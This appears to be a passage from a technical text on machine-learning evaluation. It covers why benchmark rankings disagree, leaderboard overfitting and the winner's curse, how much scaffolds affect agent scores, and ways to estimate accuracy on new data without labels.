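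Designs that lead on ImageNet may also bring little benefit on pictures that did not come from the web. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, took 19 designs already trained on ImageNet and trained them further on six practical tasks, including finding signs of diabetic eye disease, recognising animals in pictures from automatic cameras, and classifying satellite images. Across all 19, better ImageNet accuracy generally went with better results. But among designs above 70% on ImageNet, ten more points of ImageNet accuracy went with a gain of half a point or less on four of the six tasks.

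One possible reason is that a task has no room left for improvement. Fang and colleagues therefore chose four tasks from Kaggle contests, where competitors had shown what careful work could achieve. On the eye-disease task, newer designs with better ImageNet scores brought no significant gain, but varying the colour and shape of the training pictures did, so there was still room to improve.

Fang and colleagues' result is compatible with ImageNot. ImageNot has about a million pictures from the web, while each of the six practical tasks had fewer than 50,000 training pictures. Earlier work found steady gains from designs that scored better on ImageNet across 12 other datasets, all from the web. A company that sorts web photographs can therefore reasonably start with a leading ImageNet design, while a clinic with a few thousand eye scans might gain more from improving its training data.

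### Language models with different preparation

In the ImageNot experiment, every design learned from the same pictures. Language models learn from different and often secret text, so, as Hardt warned, one may outrank another only because its training included more questions of the kind in the test. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) calls this *training on the test task*. For example, a developer who wants a model to do well at school mathematics may include many mathematics problems in its training text. Unlike contamination, this does not expose the model to the test questions, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not consider it misconduct.

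Their remedy is the equal extra training that Hardt proposes. They also examined *emergence*, the apparently sudden appearance of an ability once models reach a certain size. Most of the cases they examined largely disappeared after the models received equal extra training, which suggests that differences in earlier training had contributed to the apparent jumps.

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) applied the remedy to 61 models from six families, using 24 benchmarks covering language, common sense, science, mathematics and medicine. For each benchmark, they fine-tuned every model (gave it a short round of further training) on the same examples. They tried three settings, kept the version that did best on separate validation questions and then tested that version. This produced 1,464 fine-tuned models.

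They measured agreement between benchmarks with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that compares every possible pair of models:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

For the models as released, Kendall's τ between two benchmarks' rankings averaged 0.52. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks therefore ranked a pair of models in opposite orders 24% of the time. After equal fine-tuning, the average τ rose to 0.76 and opposite orderings fell to 12%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

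| Agreement between rankings (Kendall's τ) | As released | After equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| The two mathematics benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) and the other 23 | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| Benchmarks and skill at predicting ordinary text | 0.48 | 0.74 |

The second row shows that choosing a benchmark close to one's own task may not avoid the problem. GSM8K and MathQA both test mathematics, but they rank more than a fifth of the pairs of released models differently.

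A single underlying factor accounted for 70% of the variation in the released models' benchmark scores before fine-tuning and 86% after it. Larger and more heavily trained models usually score higher on this factor. Zhang and colleagues infer that much of the apparent specialisation in released models comes from differences in how much they were trained for each kind of task.

Fine-tuning seems to have revealed differences that already existed between the models, rather than creating this agreement by making them all alike. To test this, the researchers took *base models*, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training to follow instructions. Before any fine-tuning, they ranked these models by how well they predicted articles and web pages from 2025, which were too recent to be in the training data. This ranking agreed well with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning,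 with an average τ of 0.78. For models trained to follow instructions, the average τ was only 0.51.

One objection is that most people use a model as its developer released it. If one model is better at mathematics because it was trained more on the subject, its users benefit from that training, and a test that cancels the advantage may lead them to choose a worse product. Zhang and colleagues accept that direct testing is the right guide to a model's immediate usefulness. They describe their own method as a measure of potential, for people who plan to adapt a model to a task. Those people still have to measure the adapted model's accuracy, because neither ranking predicts it.

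The method also takes more computation, many newer benchmarks have no training examples, and some companies do not let outsiders fine-tune their models. The 61 models in the experiment had at most 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, so they did not include the largest models of the time. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) removes the need for training examples by adapting models at test time through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. This made the rankings on GSM8K and MathQA much more similar. The rankings on GSM8K and a variant of it agreed both before and after the adaptation.

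Equal preparation might also change how developers behave. *Leaderboard Incentives*, a theoretical paper, treats benchmark competition as a game in which developers decide how much to train for the test. Under current rules the game has no stable outcome, because some developer can always gain by changing how much it trains for the test. If the organisers tune every model before testing, then under some mild conditions the game has exactly one stable outcome, which ranks the models by their underlying quality.

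### How the choice of tasks decides the winner

When benchmarks disagree, a leaderboard has to combine them, usually by averaging. The result then depends on which tasks the organisers included. In this made-up example, A and B are strong models, while C and D are two versions of a weak model that happens to read well:

| | Reading | Mathematics | Coding | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 70 | 50 | 70.0 |
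| B | 80 | 72 | 64 | 72.0 |
| C | 85 | 40 | 30 | 51.7 |
| D | 84 | 38 | 28 | 50.0 |

B's average is two points higher than A's. Without the coding task, A would lead by four points, 80 to 76. Both averages are correct, but the one without coding is a better guide for a user who never writes code.

Average scores also give more influence to a task with widely spread scores than to one on which all models score about the same. Some organisers avoid this by averaging each model's ranks across tasks instead, but then adding weaker models can change the winner. If only A and B compete, B comes first on mathematics and coding and second on reading, for an average rank of 1.33, and A's is 1.67. Now add C and D. The ranks of A and B stay the same on mathematics and coding, but on reading C and D finish between them and push B from second place to fourth. B's average rank becomes 2.00 while A's stays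 at 1.67, so A takes the lead, although A and B gave the same answers as before.

Averaging scores would have prevented this reversal, but tasks with widely spread scores would have dominated the average. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Zhang and Hardt that the more model rankings differ from task to task, the more easily a small change to the benchmark can alter the combined ranking.

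Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021), in *The Benchmark Lottery*, showed how much the choice of tasks could affect rankings on SuperGLUE, then a leading test of language understanding. They ranked 55 models by their scores on different subsets of its eight tasks. The 70 possible subsets of four tasks produced six different winners, and almost 60 of the 70 rankings of the top three models disagreed with one another. Many of the models were variations on one design, so small chance differences may explain part of this, but researchers were publishing claims that such variations were superior.

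Dehghani and colleagues call this a lottery because a method's reputation may depend on which tasks the field happened to adopt. Averaging scores across tasks also favors models that do fairly well on all of them, and may hide one that excels at a single task. In fields without a standard set of tasks, such as recommendation systems, researchers can improve their chances of a good result by choosing which datasets to test on.

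### Rankings that differ between groups of users

People's rankings of models can differ as much as rankings from different tasks do. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) analysed about 89,000 votes on 52 models in 116 languages. The votes came from Arena, a site where users compare the answers of two language models. They fitted one Bradley-Terry ranking to all the votes, and separate rankings to votes grouped by language, language family, type of task and time.

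The models in the overall top five moved by an average of 5 to 14 places in the rankings for different language families. Grok-4 was among those five, but came last for the Afro-Asiatic family, which includes Arabic and Hebrew. Language affected the rankings more than the type of task. The researchers then looked for a small set of rankings that would suit most users, and found five that together fitted over 96% of the votes. By the same standard, the single overall ranking fitted only 21%.

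Some of this disagreement could be chance. The analysis ranked 52 models, and some groups had as few as 50 votes, so their rankings will be extreme and unreliable. Separate rankings also fit better partly because they can follow the votes more closely, and the researchers judged the fit at least partly on votes they had used to build the rankings. They also point out that many votes cancel, with one user preferring the first model of a pair and another the second, but this need not mean that users belong to groups with different tastes. If every user had a 60% chance of preferring the first model, 100 votes would typically split 60 to 40, and 80 of them would cancel.

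Still, the language rankings differed much more than rankings based on randomly chosen votes, so chance probably doesn't explain all of the difference. The overall ranking gives the most weight to the languages with the most votes. A company that serves Arabic speakers could use the overall ranking to shortlist models, but would need comparisons in Arabic to choose between them.

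## What leaderboard records show about scores and ranks

Testing models on new data takes new labels and a lot of computing, so researchers have reanalysed the large records of scores that contests and leaderboards have already produced. They wanted to find out how far published scores are from the models' true performance and how easily the published ranking could have been different.

### Public and hidden scores on Kaggle

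The competition website Kaggle divides each contest's test cases, usually at random, into a public part and a private part. Contestants submit predictions for all the cases without seeing the answers or knowing which part each case belongs to. The site shows only the public scores until the deadline, then releases the private scores, which decide the winner.

Contestants can tune their models to the public cases but not to the private ones. If the split is random, both sets come from the same population, so distribution shift can't explain a lower score on the private cases. Possible distribution shift was the main difficulty in interpreting the rebuilt image tests.

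*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 classification contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. In 29 of the 34 contests that used plain accuracy, the average gap between public and private accuracy was within about two percentage points, and the gaps went in both directions about equally, as chance would predict. Public and private scores nearly matched even in the contest with the most submissions, 35,247.

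The five exceptions had unusual test data. In one, the split was not properly random. Another had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. The other three had between 90 and 209 cases in the public or private part. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test cases as a reasonable minimum for protection against overfitting, although they want broader evidence before making it a general rule.

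Overfitting should be worst among the leaders, who have tuned their models the most, so the researchers looked separately at the top 10% of submissions by public score. In the four accuracy contests with the most submissions, the largest drop from public to private score among these leaders was about one point, in a contest to predict insurance purchases. In a speech-recognition contest, the leaders' private scores were about a point higher than their public ones.

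A stricter check did find signs of overfitting. The researchers took each submission's total mistakes and calculated how often a random split would produce a gap as large as the real one. Large gaps were more common than chance predicts in most of the four biggest contests, especially among the top 10%. They were least common among teams' first submissions, which nobody had yet tuned using the public score. But in a test with 200,000 cases, even a tiny gap is statistically significant, and many contestants used the same software, so their gaps were not independent.

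On Kaggle, the public score was usually a good estimate of absolute performance on new cases from the same population. The ranks could be much less stable, and they are harder to predict than the scores when many competitors are close together. Kaggle users call the change in order between the public and private leaderboards the "shake-up". Roelofs and colleagues chose not to use it as a measure of overfitting because chance alone can cause a large shake-up. If 300 teams have scores evenly spread between 80.0% and 80.5%, a team that loses 0.2 points relative to the others falls about 120 places, even though its public score was nearly right.

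### Why the top score is usually too high

The leader on a leaderboard is usually lucky in its test tasks as well as good, like the best of many settings that a developer tries. The leader's score therefore tends to be too high, even if nobody has tuned a model to the test. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the winning bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize.

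Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, simulated two models with true success rates of 50.0% and 50.5% on tests of 500 tasks. The higher score averaged 51.5%, but the winner's true rate averaged only 50.3%, so the winning score was about 1.2 points too high. The weaker model won 43% of the time. When the true rates differed by ten points, the excess almost disappeared, because luck hardly affected which model won.

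The top score exceeds the model's true success rate by more, on average, when more evenly matched models compete. If the models' errors are independent, the average excess is 0.56 standard errors with two equally good models, 1.54 with ten and 2.51 with a hundred. On 500 tasks with a true success rate of 50%, that is 1.3, 3.4 and 5.6 percentage points.

Real models fail on many of the same tasks, which reduces the excess, because luck they share can't change which model comes first. Luck they don't share also affects the rest of the list, so among equally good models, those near the top tend to have scores that are too high and those near the bottom tend to have scores that are too low.

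### Estimating the excess by resampling

Nobody knows the true success rates of real models, so Xu and colleagues estimate the excess from the task-by-task results. For a test of *N* tasks, their method works like this:

1. Choose a number *m* smaller than *N* and draw *m* tasks at random, allowing repeats. Use the same draw for every model.
2. Rank the models on the drawn tasks. Take the winner's score on the draw and subtract its score on the full test.
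3. Repeat this thousands of times, average the differences and multiply by √(*m*/*N*).

With *B* draws, the estimate is

$$\text{excess} = \sqrt{\frac{m}{N}}\cdot\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\big(\text{winner's score on draw } b - \text{the same model's full score}\big)$$

Scores on the full test serve as the true scores, and each draw serves as a test whose winner may have been lucky. Repeating the calculation for the model in second or tenth place on each draw gives a correction for that position.

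The usual version of this procedure, the bootstrap, draws as many tasks as the full test contains, which works badly when models are nearly tied. Suppose two equally good models happened to score 80% and 79%. The bootstrap draws would preserve that one-point gap on average, so the luckier model would win too many of them and the estimated excess would be too small.

A draw of fewer tasks is noisier. If the draw is small enough, its noise hides chance gaps like this one but not large real gaps. The factor √(*m*/*N*) then scales the result back to the noise level of the full test.

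But draws that are too small also hide real differences. In the simulation with a ten-point gap, the true excess was almost zero, but the average correction was 0.18 points with draws of 268 tasks and 0.82 points with draws of 41. Xu and colleagues use a draw size of *m* = *N*<sup>0.9</sup>, rounded down, which is 268 for a test of 500 tasks. In simulations, this did about as well as any other choice unless all the models were tied.

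### The leaders on SWE-bench Verified

Xu and colleagues applied the method to the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard of February 2026, which had 173 entries and 500 tasks. The top two entries tied at 79.2%, and they estimated the excess at 0.9 points.

| Entry (scaffold and model) | Score | Corrected score | 80% rank interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| live-SWE with Claude 4.5 Opus | 79.2% | 78.3% | 1–6 |
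| Sonar with Claude 4.5 Opus | 79.2% | 78.3% | 1–6 |
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 78.2% | 1–7 |
| live-SWE with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | 76.7% | 2–13 |

The rank intervals come from the same draws and show the range of ranks each entry took, leaving out roughly its best 10% and worst 10% of results. The two leaders won 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws. The third-placed entry, whose corrected score is only 0.1 points below theirs, won 26.4%.

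To show which entries the test can't separate, Xu and colleagues put neighbouring entries in the same tier if their rank intervals all share at least one rank. The top tier has 13 entries, all of which could plausibly have finished sixth. With 95% intervals, it would have 24.

The tier may be somewhat too large, because a draw of 268 tasks changes the entries' ranks more than a new test of 500 would. A direct paired comparison may also show that one entry in the tier is better than another.

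These uncertainties are large compared with the gains that set records. During 2025 the top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times, by a median of 0.8 points. Seven of the rises were smaller than the 0.9-point excess, so the headline scores were weak evidence that those seven systems were better than the previous leaders. They may still have been better, since the 0.9 points is an estimate for the leaders of 2026.

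Sampling error is a larger problem than the winner's curse when estimating a model's true success rate. A score of 79.2% on 500 tasks has a margin of error of about 3.6 points either way. Correcting for the winner's curse moves the centre of that range down by 0.9 points and leaves most of its width.

### How much the excess varies

Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated excess ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and it was more than one point on seven of them. Twelve of the 14 had more than one entry in the top tier. The table shows six of the benchmarks.

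| Benchmark | Tasks | Entries | Top score | Estimated excess | Entries in top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 3.86 points | 19 |
| Tau2-Bench, airline customer service | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 3.07 points | 5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.7% | 1.50 points | 9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 0.90 points | 13 |
| Tau2-Bench, telecom customer service | 114 | 7 | 98.2% | 0.18 points | 1 |
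| WildBench, answers to user requests | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 0.09 points | 2 |

The two tests with only 50 tasks have the largest excess. Among closely matched models, the excess is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes about four times as many tasks. Even when the excess is small, there may be no clear winner. On WildBench, the top score is almost unbiased, but two models share the top tier.

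Xu and colleagues tested the correction by randomly splitting each benchmark's tasks in half 200 times, ranking the models on one half and checking the winners' scores on the other. A benchmark's average error was typically 2.38 points in size before the correction and 0.73 after it. In a simulation modelled on SWE-bench Verified, the winner's score exceeded its known true success rate by an average of 1.41 points before the correction and 0.21 after it. The typical error in a single winner's score fell much less, from 1.97 to 1.55 points, because the method can't measure how lucky a particular winner was.

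The method corrects only for luck in the choice of tasks, not for contamination or tuning to the test. It uses each model's recorded answers, so it misses the variation that would appear if the models tried the tasks again. The theory treats tasks as independent, although the 500 in SWE-bench Verified come from only 12 software projects. In a separate check, three ways of handling that grouping gave similar corrections for the leaders, from 1.12 to 1.20 points.

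### Reliability for ranking and for scores

Both the choice of tasks and the scaffold around the model can affect an agent's score. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) separate these influences in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* using generalizability theory, a method from educational and psychological testing that Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book.

The theory divides the variation in results into parts:

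- **Model:** Some models do better than others across all tasks and scaffolds.
- **Task:** Some tasks are harder than others for every model.
- **Scaffold:** Some scaffolds raise or lower every model's results.
- **Interactions:** A model may be especially good at certain tasks or work especially well with a certain scaffold. A scaffold may also suit certain tasks.
- **Residual:** This is the variation that nothing else explains.

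Each part has a variance, *V*, which measures its size. *Relative reliability* is the share of the variation in models' relative standing that comes from real differences between the models. For a test with *n<sub>t</sub>* tasks and *n<sub>s</sub>* scaffolds, it is

$$\frac{V_{\text{model}}}{V_{\text{model}} + \dfrac{V_{\text{model×task}}}{n_t} + \dfrac{V_{\text{model×scaffold}}}{n_s} + \dfrac{V_{\text{residual}}}{n_t n_s}}$$

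Hard tasks and poor scaffolds don't appear in this formula, because they lower every model's score equally and leave the order alone. *Absolute reliability* asks whether the scores themselves would stay the same with different tasks and scaffolds, so it has to count those shifts as error:

$$\frac{V_{\text{model}}}{V_{\text{model}} + \dfrac{V_{\text{task}} + V_{\text{model×task}}}{n_t} + \dfrac{V_{\text{scaffold}} + V_{\text{model×scaffold}}}{n_s} + \dfrac{V_{\text{task×scaffold}} + V_{\text{residual}}}{n_t n_s}}$$

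The second formula adds variances to the denominator, and a variance can't be negative, so absolute reliability can never be higher than relative reliability for the same test and the same variances.

In this made-up example, the test has 50 tasks and one scaffold, and the model variance is 1. Interactions not listed in the table are zero.

| Source of error | Variance | Divided by | Error in ranking | Error in scores |
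|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 30 | 50 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Scaffold | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Model-by-task | 5 | 50 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Residual | 20 | 50 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Total | | | 0.5 | 3.1 |

Relative reliability is 1/(1 + 0.5) = 0.67 and absolute reliability is 1/(1 + 3.1) = 0.24, so the results are fairly good for ranking the models but poor for measuring their absolute performance.

The best way to improve the test depends on which of the two the evaluator wants:

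| Design | Runs per model | Relative reliability | Absolute reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tasks, 1 scaffold | 50 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| 250 tasks, 1 scaffold | 250 | 0.91 | 0.31 |
| 50 tasks, 5 scaffolds | 250 | 0.85 | 0.46 |
| Unlimited tasks, 1 scaffold | Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.33 |

With 250 runs per model, an evaluator gets more reliable rankings by dividing the runs among more tasks, but more reliable absolute scores by dividing them among more scaffolds. With only one scaffold, absolute reliability can't exceed 0.33 however many tasks are used, because the same scaffold effect is present in every task's score.

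If scaffolds suit some models better than others, there is a limit to how reliable adding tasks can make the ranking, too. Adding a model-by-scaffold variance of 1 to the original example lowers relative reliability from 0.67 to 0.40, and even unlimited tasks could raise it only to 0.50.

Both kinds of reliability compare the error with the differences between models. If all the models are nearly equal, reliability will be low even when each score is accurate to within a point. A low value therefore doesn't show how large the error is in points, and the value can change when the same test is used on different models.

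### Ranking agents and ranking the models inside them

Hardy and colleagues analysed nearly 30,000 runs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which covers 54 models, 13 scaffolds and nine benchmarks. The tasks include web navigation, scientific programming and customer service, and each run counts as a pass or a fail.

Their main results are on the log-odds scale, which replaces a success rate *p* with the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). A rate of 50% becomes 0, 73% becomes about 1 and 88% about 2. This stretches differences near 0% and 100%, as did the scale on which models' accuracies fell along a line. Reliability on the log-odds scale describes differences in log-odds, not in percentage points.

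Across the nine benchmarks, rankings of fixed systems (a particular model with a particular scaffold) had a reliability between 0.935 and 0.994 on the log-odds scale. Rankings of the underlying models, computed from the same runs, had a reliability between 0.148 and 0.841. The first calculation treats differences between scaffolds as real, because a company choosing a finished agent benefits from a good scaffold. The second treats a model's good fit with one scaffold as error, because it is meant for someone who wants to know which model is better regardless of scaffold.

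A reliability of 0.99 is compatible with the 13 entries that Xu and colleagues couldn't separate, because reliability describes the whole field, from the weakest system to the strongest. A test can separate good systems from bad ones very reliably and still fail to settle the order of the top few.

Hardy and colleagues also calculated how well the model ranking from one scaffold would agree with the ranking from another on the same tasks. On the log-odds scale, agreement ranged from 0.151 on Online Mind2Web, a web-navigation benchmark, to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, a scientific programming benchmark. The scaffold often affected which tasks an agent solved more than how many it solved. Across the leaderboard, the researchers estimated an 84% probability that success on particular tasks varies more with the scaffold than with the model.

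Adding more tasks would make the model rankings only slightly more reliable. With unlimited tasks of the same kind, log-odds reliability would rise by at most about 0.10 on any benchmark. Online Mind2Web already has 300 tasks, and unlimited tasks would raise its reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153. As in the made-up example, extra tasks would still measure the same few combinations of model and scaffold.

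The exact values are uncertain because the leaderboard has few scaffolds per benchmark. Six of the nine benchmarks had only two, and the others had three. On USACO, a set of competitive-programming problems, there were 14 combinations of model and scaffold across 13 models, so only one model ran with both scaffolds. With so little overlap, it is hard to tell from the data alone how well different scaffolds suit different models, and the estimates depend heavily on the assumptions of the statistical model. For Online Mind2Web, the 95% interval for agreement between scaffolds runs from 0.004 to 0.577.

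Spreading the tasks over several benchmarks would help more, at least for ranking models across many kinds of work. With the same total number of tasks, the projected log-odds reliability was about 0.44 when all the tasks came from one benchmark and 0.75 when they were spread over all nine. The full set of runs cost more than $47,000. Hardy and colleagues calculate that about 14 tasks per benchmark, costing $8,144, would give a reliability of about 0.71. When they ranked the systems on random sets of 15 tasks per benchmark, the order correlated at 0.93 with the full leaderboard, although an entry moved by about four places on average.

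Scores were much less reliable than rankings. Hardy and colleagues measured absolute reliability in a separate analysis on the pass-or-fail scale, so the results aren't directly comparable with the log-odds figures. On that scale, absolute reliability was lower than relative reliability on all nine benchmarks, and on several it stayed near zero even as more tasks made the rankings more reliable. The researchers present this analysis as an illustration, but they conclude that these benchmarks have too little signal for any reliable absolute scoring.

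### One model with two scaffolds

ARC-AGI-3 shows how much a scaffold can change a score. The benchmark consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, describes its two scaffolds in *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. The standard scaffold lets a model carry forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning from one step to the next and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

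In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% on the standard setup of the same benchmark, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). A score reported without its setup could therefore be off by about 30 points.

The order of the leading models also seems to depend on the scaffold. Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, about nine points more than Astra. In the official table, ARC Prize's *Results*, Astra leads Fable, 100% to 97.72%. The table doesn't name the scaffolds, but Fable presumably used the adapter, since its score there is far above 79%.

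For the earlier GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six settings of how much the model reasons before it acts:

| Reasoning setting | Standard scaffold | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

On the standard scaffold, the settings' scores differ by as much as 45 points, and the maximum setting ranks first. With the adapter, the scores are within about three points of one another and "high" ranks first, though gaps that small may be due to chance. A developer choosing a setting from the standard results would give a lot of weight to a difference that nearly disappears with the adapter.

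Comparing scores across scaffolds can also exaggerate progress. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 7.8% on the standard scaffold in July 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with the adapter in September, an apparent rise of 92 points. On the standard scaffold, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, a rise of 55 points.

Using the same scaffold for every model doesn't settle whether the comparison is fair. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that GPT-5.6 Sol's low score came largely from the setup. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the official scaffold discarded the model's reasoning after every action. ARC Prize replied that it left out developers' special settings to keep comparisons fair. Part of the dispute was whether ARC Prize's standard connection to the models lacked features that Anthropic's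 already had. If so, identical treatment might have put OpenAI's model at a disadvantage.

ARC Prize now reports both results. It uses the standard scaffold to compare models through the same minimal interface, and the adapter to measure how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. A company that runs the model through its own software is using a third scaffold, so the published scores may not apply.

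## Estimating accuracy on new data with few labels or none

A company in that position can test the model on its own cases, but somebody has to supply the right answers. A hospital may have thousands of scans on file, but a specialist has to read each one before it can be used as a test case. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate a model's accuracy from many cases without known answers, called unlabelled cases, either alone or with a few labelled ones.

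### Why unlabelled cases are not enough

Suppose a model reads chest X-rays and reports illness whenever it finds a shadow. In the original test, 100 patients were ill and 100 were healthy. The model found a shadow in 90 of the ill patients and 40 of the healthy ones, so it was right about 150 of the 200, or 75%. At a new hospital it finds a shadow in 160 of 200 patients, and nobody yet knows who is ill. At least two explanations fit:

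- More patients are ill, but illness and health look the same as before. To produce 160 shadows, 160 of the patients must be ill. The model is then right about 168 patients, or 84%.
- More patients have shadows, perhaps because more of them smoke, but a shadow means the same as before. Of every 130 patients with a shadow, 90 are ill, and of every 70 without one, 60 are healthy. The model is then right about 145 patients, or 72.5%.

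The X-rays and the model's answers are the same under both explanations, so we can't tell from the unlabelled X-rays which explanation is right. Yet accuracy rises by nine points under one and falls by 2.5 under the other. Statisticians call a change in how common each correct answer is *label shift*, and a change in the inputs alone *covariate shift*.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Even with complete knowledge of the original population and of every input in the new one, calculating an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new population requires assumptions that determine how inputs and labels are related there. Knowing that relationship would also be enough to build the best possible classifier. Every method of estimating accuracy without labels therefore depends on an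 assumption about the shift, stated or not, and fails under some other shift.

### Reweighting the old test

The simplest assumption is that the mix of cases has changed but the model does as well as before on each kind. Suppose a model is right on 95% of easy cases and 60% of hard ones. If 80% of the test cases are easy, its score is

$$0.8 \times 95\% + 0.2 \times 60\% = 88\%$$

If only half of the target population is easy, its accuracy there should be

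$$0.5 \times 95\% + 0.5 \times 60\% = 77.5\%$$

This is the same as counting each hard test case 2.5 times and each easy one 0.625 times. The weight for each kind of case is its share of the target population divided by its share of the test set.

Weighting works only if the user can recognise hard cases without knowing their answers, and if accuracy on each kind of case is the same on the new data as in the test. If the new hard cases are a little harder than those in the test and the model gets only half of them right, its real accuracy is 72.5%. Every kind of target case must also appear in the test. The vendor in the earlier document example tested only typed pages, so no weighting could have predicted how its tools would do on phone photographs.

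Reweighting also makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 test cases, the standard error grows from 1.0 to about 1.8 points, because half of the estimate now depends on only 200 hard cases.

Under label shift, the weights belong to the answers instead, so the user needs to know how common each answer is in the target population. Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, describes a standard way to estimate this from the model's own output. For the X-rays it gives

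$$\text{share ill} = \frac{\text{share flagged} - \text{false-alarm rate}}{\text{detection rate} - \text{false-alarm rate}} = \frac{0.80 - 0.40}{0.90 - 0.40} = 0.80$$

The calculation is right if the detection and false-alarm rates have stayed the same. If the extra shadows come from smoking, it wrongly indicates an epidemic.

### Confidence and calibration

Most classifiers attach a probability, or confidence, to each answer. A model is calibrated if these probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The idea comes from weather forecasting. A calibrated model's average confidence estimates its accuracy without labels. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) gives the example of a calibrated detector with an average confidence of 0.9, which should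 be right about 90% of the time.

Modern neural networks are usually overconfident, and developers often correct this with temperature scaling. A network calculates a raw score *z<sub>j</sub>* for each category *j* and converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every raw score by a number *T* first:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}$$

If there are two categories and their raw scores differ by 4, the model's confidence is 98% with *T* = 1 and 88% with *T* = 2. Changing *T* doesn't change which category has the highest score, so the model's answers stay the same. The developer chooses *T* using labelled cases, for instance so that the model's average confidence on those cases equals its accuracy.

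Temperature scaling calibrates the model for the population that the labelled cases came from. On naturally shifted versions of ImageNet, Garg and colleagues found that average confidence differed from true accuracy by 18 points before temperature scaling and by six points after. To calibrate the model for the new population, the developer would need labels from that population, which are missing. Moreo proves that a perfect solution to any one of three problems under shift would solve the other two: calibrating a model, estimating how common each answer is, and predicting accuracy.

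### A threshold on confidence

Garg and colleagues' own method, average thresholded confidence, does not require the confidence values to be right. It works like this:

1. Take labelled cases from the original population and calculate the model's accuracy and its confidence on each case.
2. Find the threshold at which the share of cases above it equals the accuracy. If the model got 880 of 1,000 cases right, 880 cases should lie above the threshold.
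3. Apply the same threshold to unlabelled target cases. If 775 of 1,000 lie above it, the estimated accuracy is 77.5%.

The number of cases above the threshold has to match the number the model gets right, and keep matching when the population changes, but the cases themselves can differ. The best version measures confidence by how concentrated the model's probabilities are across all the categories, rather than by the highest probability alone.

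The table shows the average error of the estimates, in percentage points, for networks of one design after temperature scaling.

| Target data | Average confidence | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10, rebuilt test set | 6.9 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10, pictures altered by software | 11.9 | 3.9 |
| Satellite images, natural shifts | 12.8 | 2.7 |
| 13 broad categories, unfamiliar subtypes | 21.6 | 6.6 |
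| 26 categories of object, unfamiliar subtypes | 29.9 | 18.3 |

In the last two rows, the network was tested on subtypes of each category that were missing from its training data, as if it had learned "dog" from terriers and spaniels and then had to classify greyhounds. An error of 18 points is too large for most decisions, although thresholded confidence still did better than the other methods compared.

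A simplified model in Garg and colleagues' paper helps explain when the threshold gives accurate estimates. In the model, a classifier uses two features, one that always indicates the right answer and a shortcut that usually does. If the shortcut becomes less reliable in the target population, accuracy falls, and with enough data the method predicts the fall correctly. But if the target population lacks the cases in which the reliable feature is strongest, the method overestimates accuracy.

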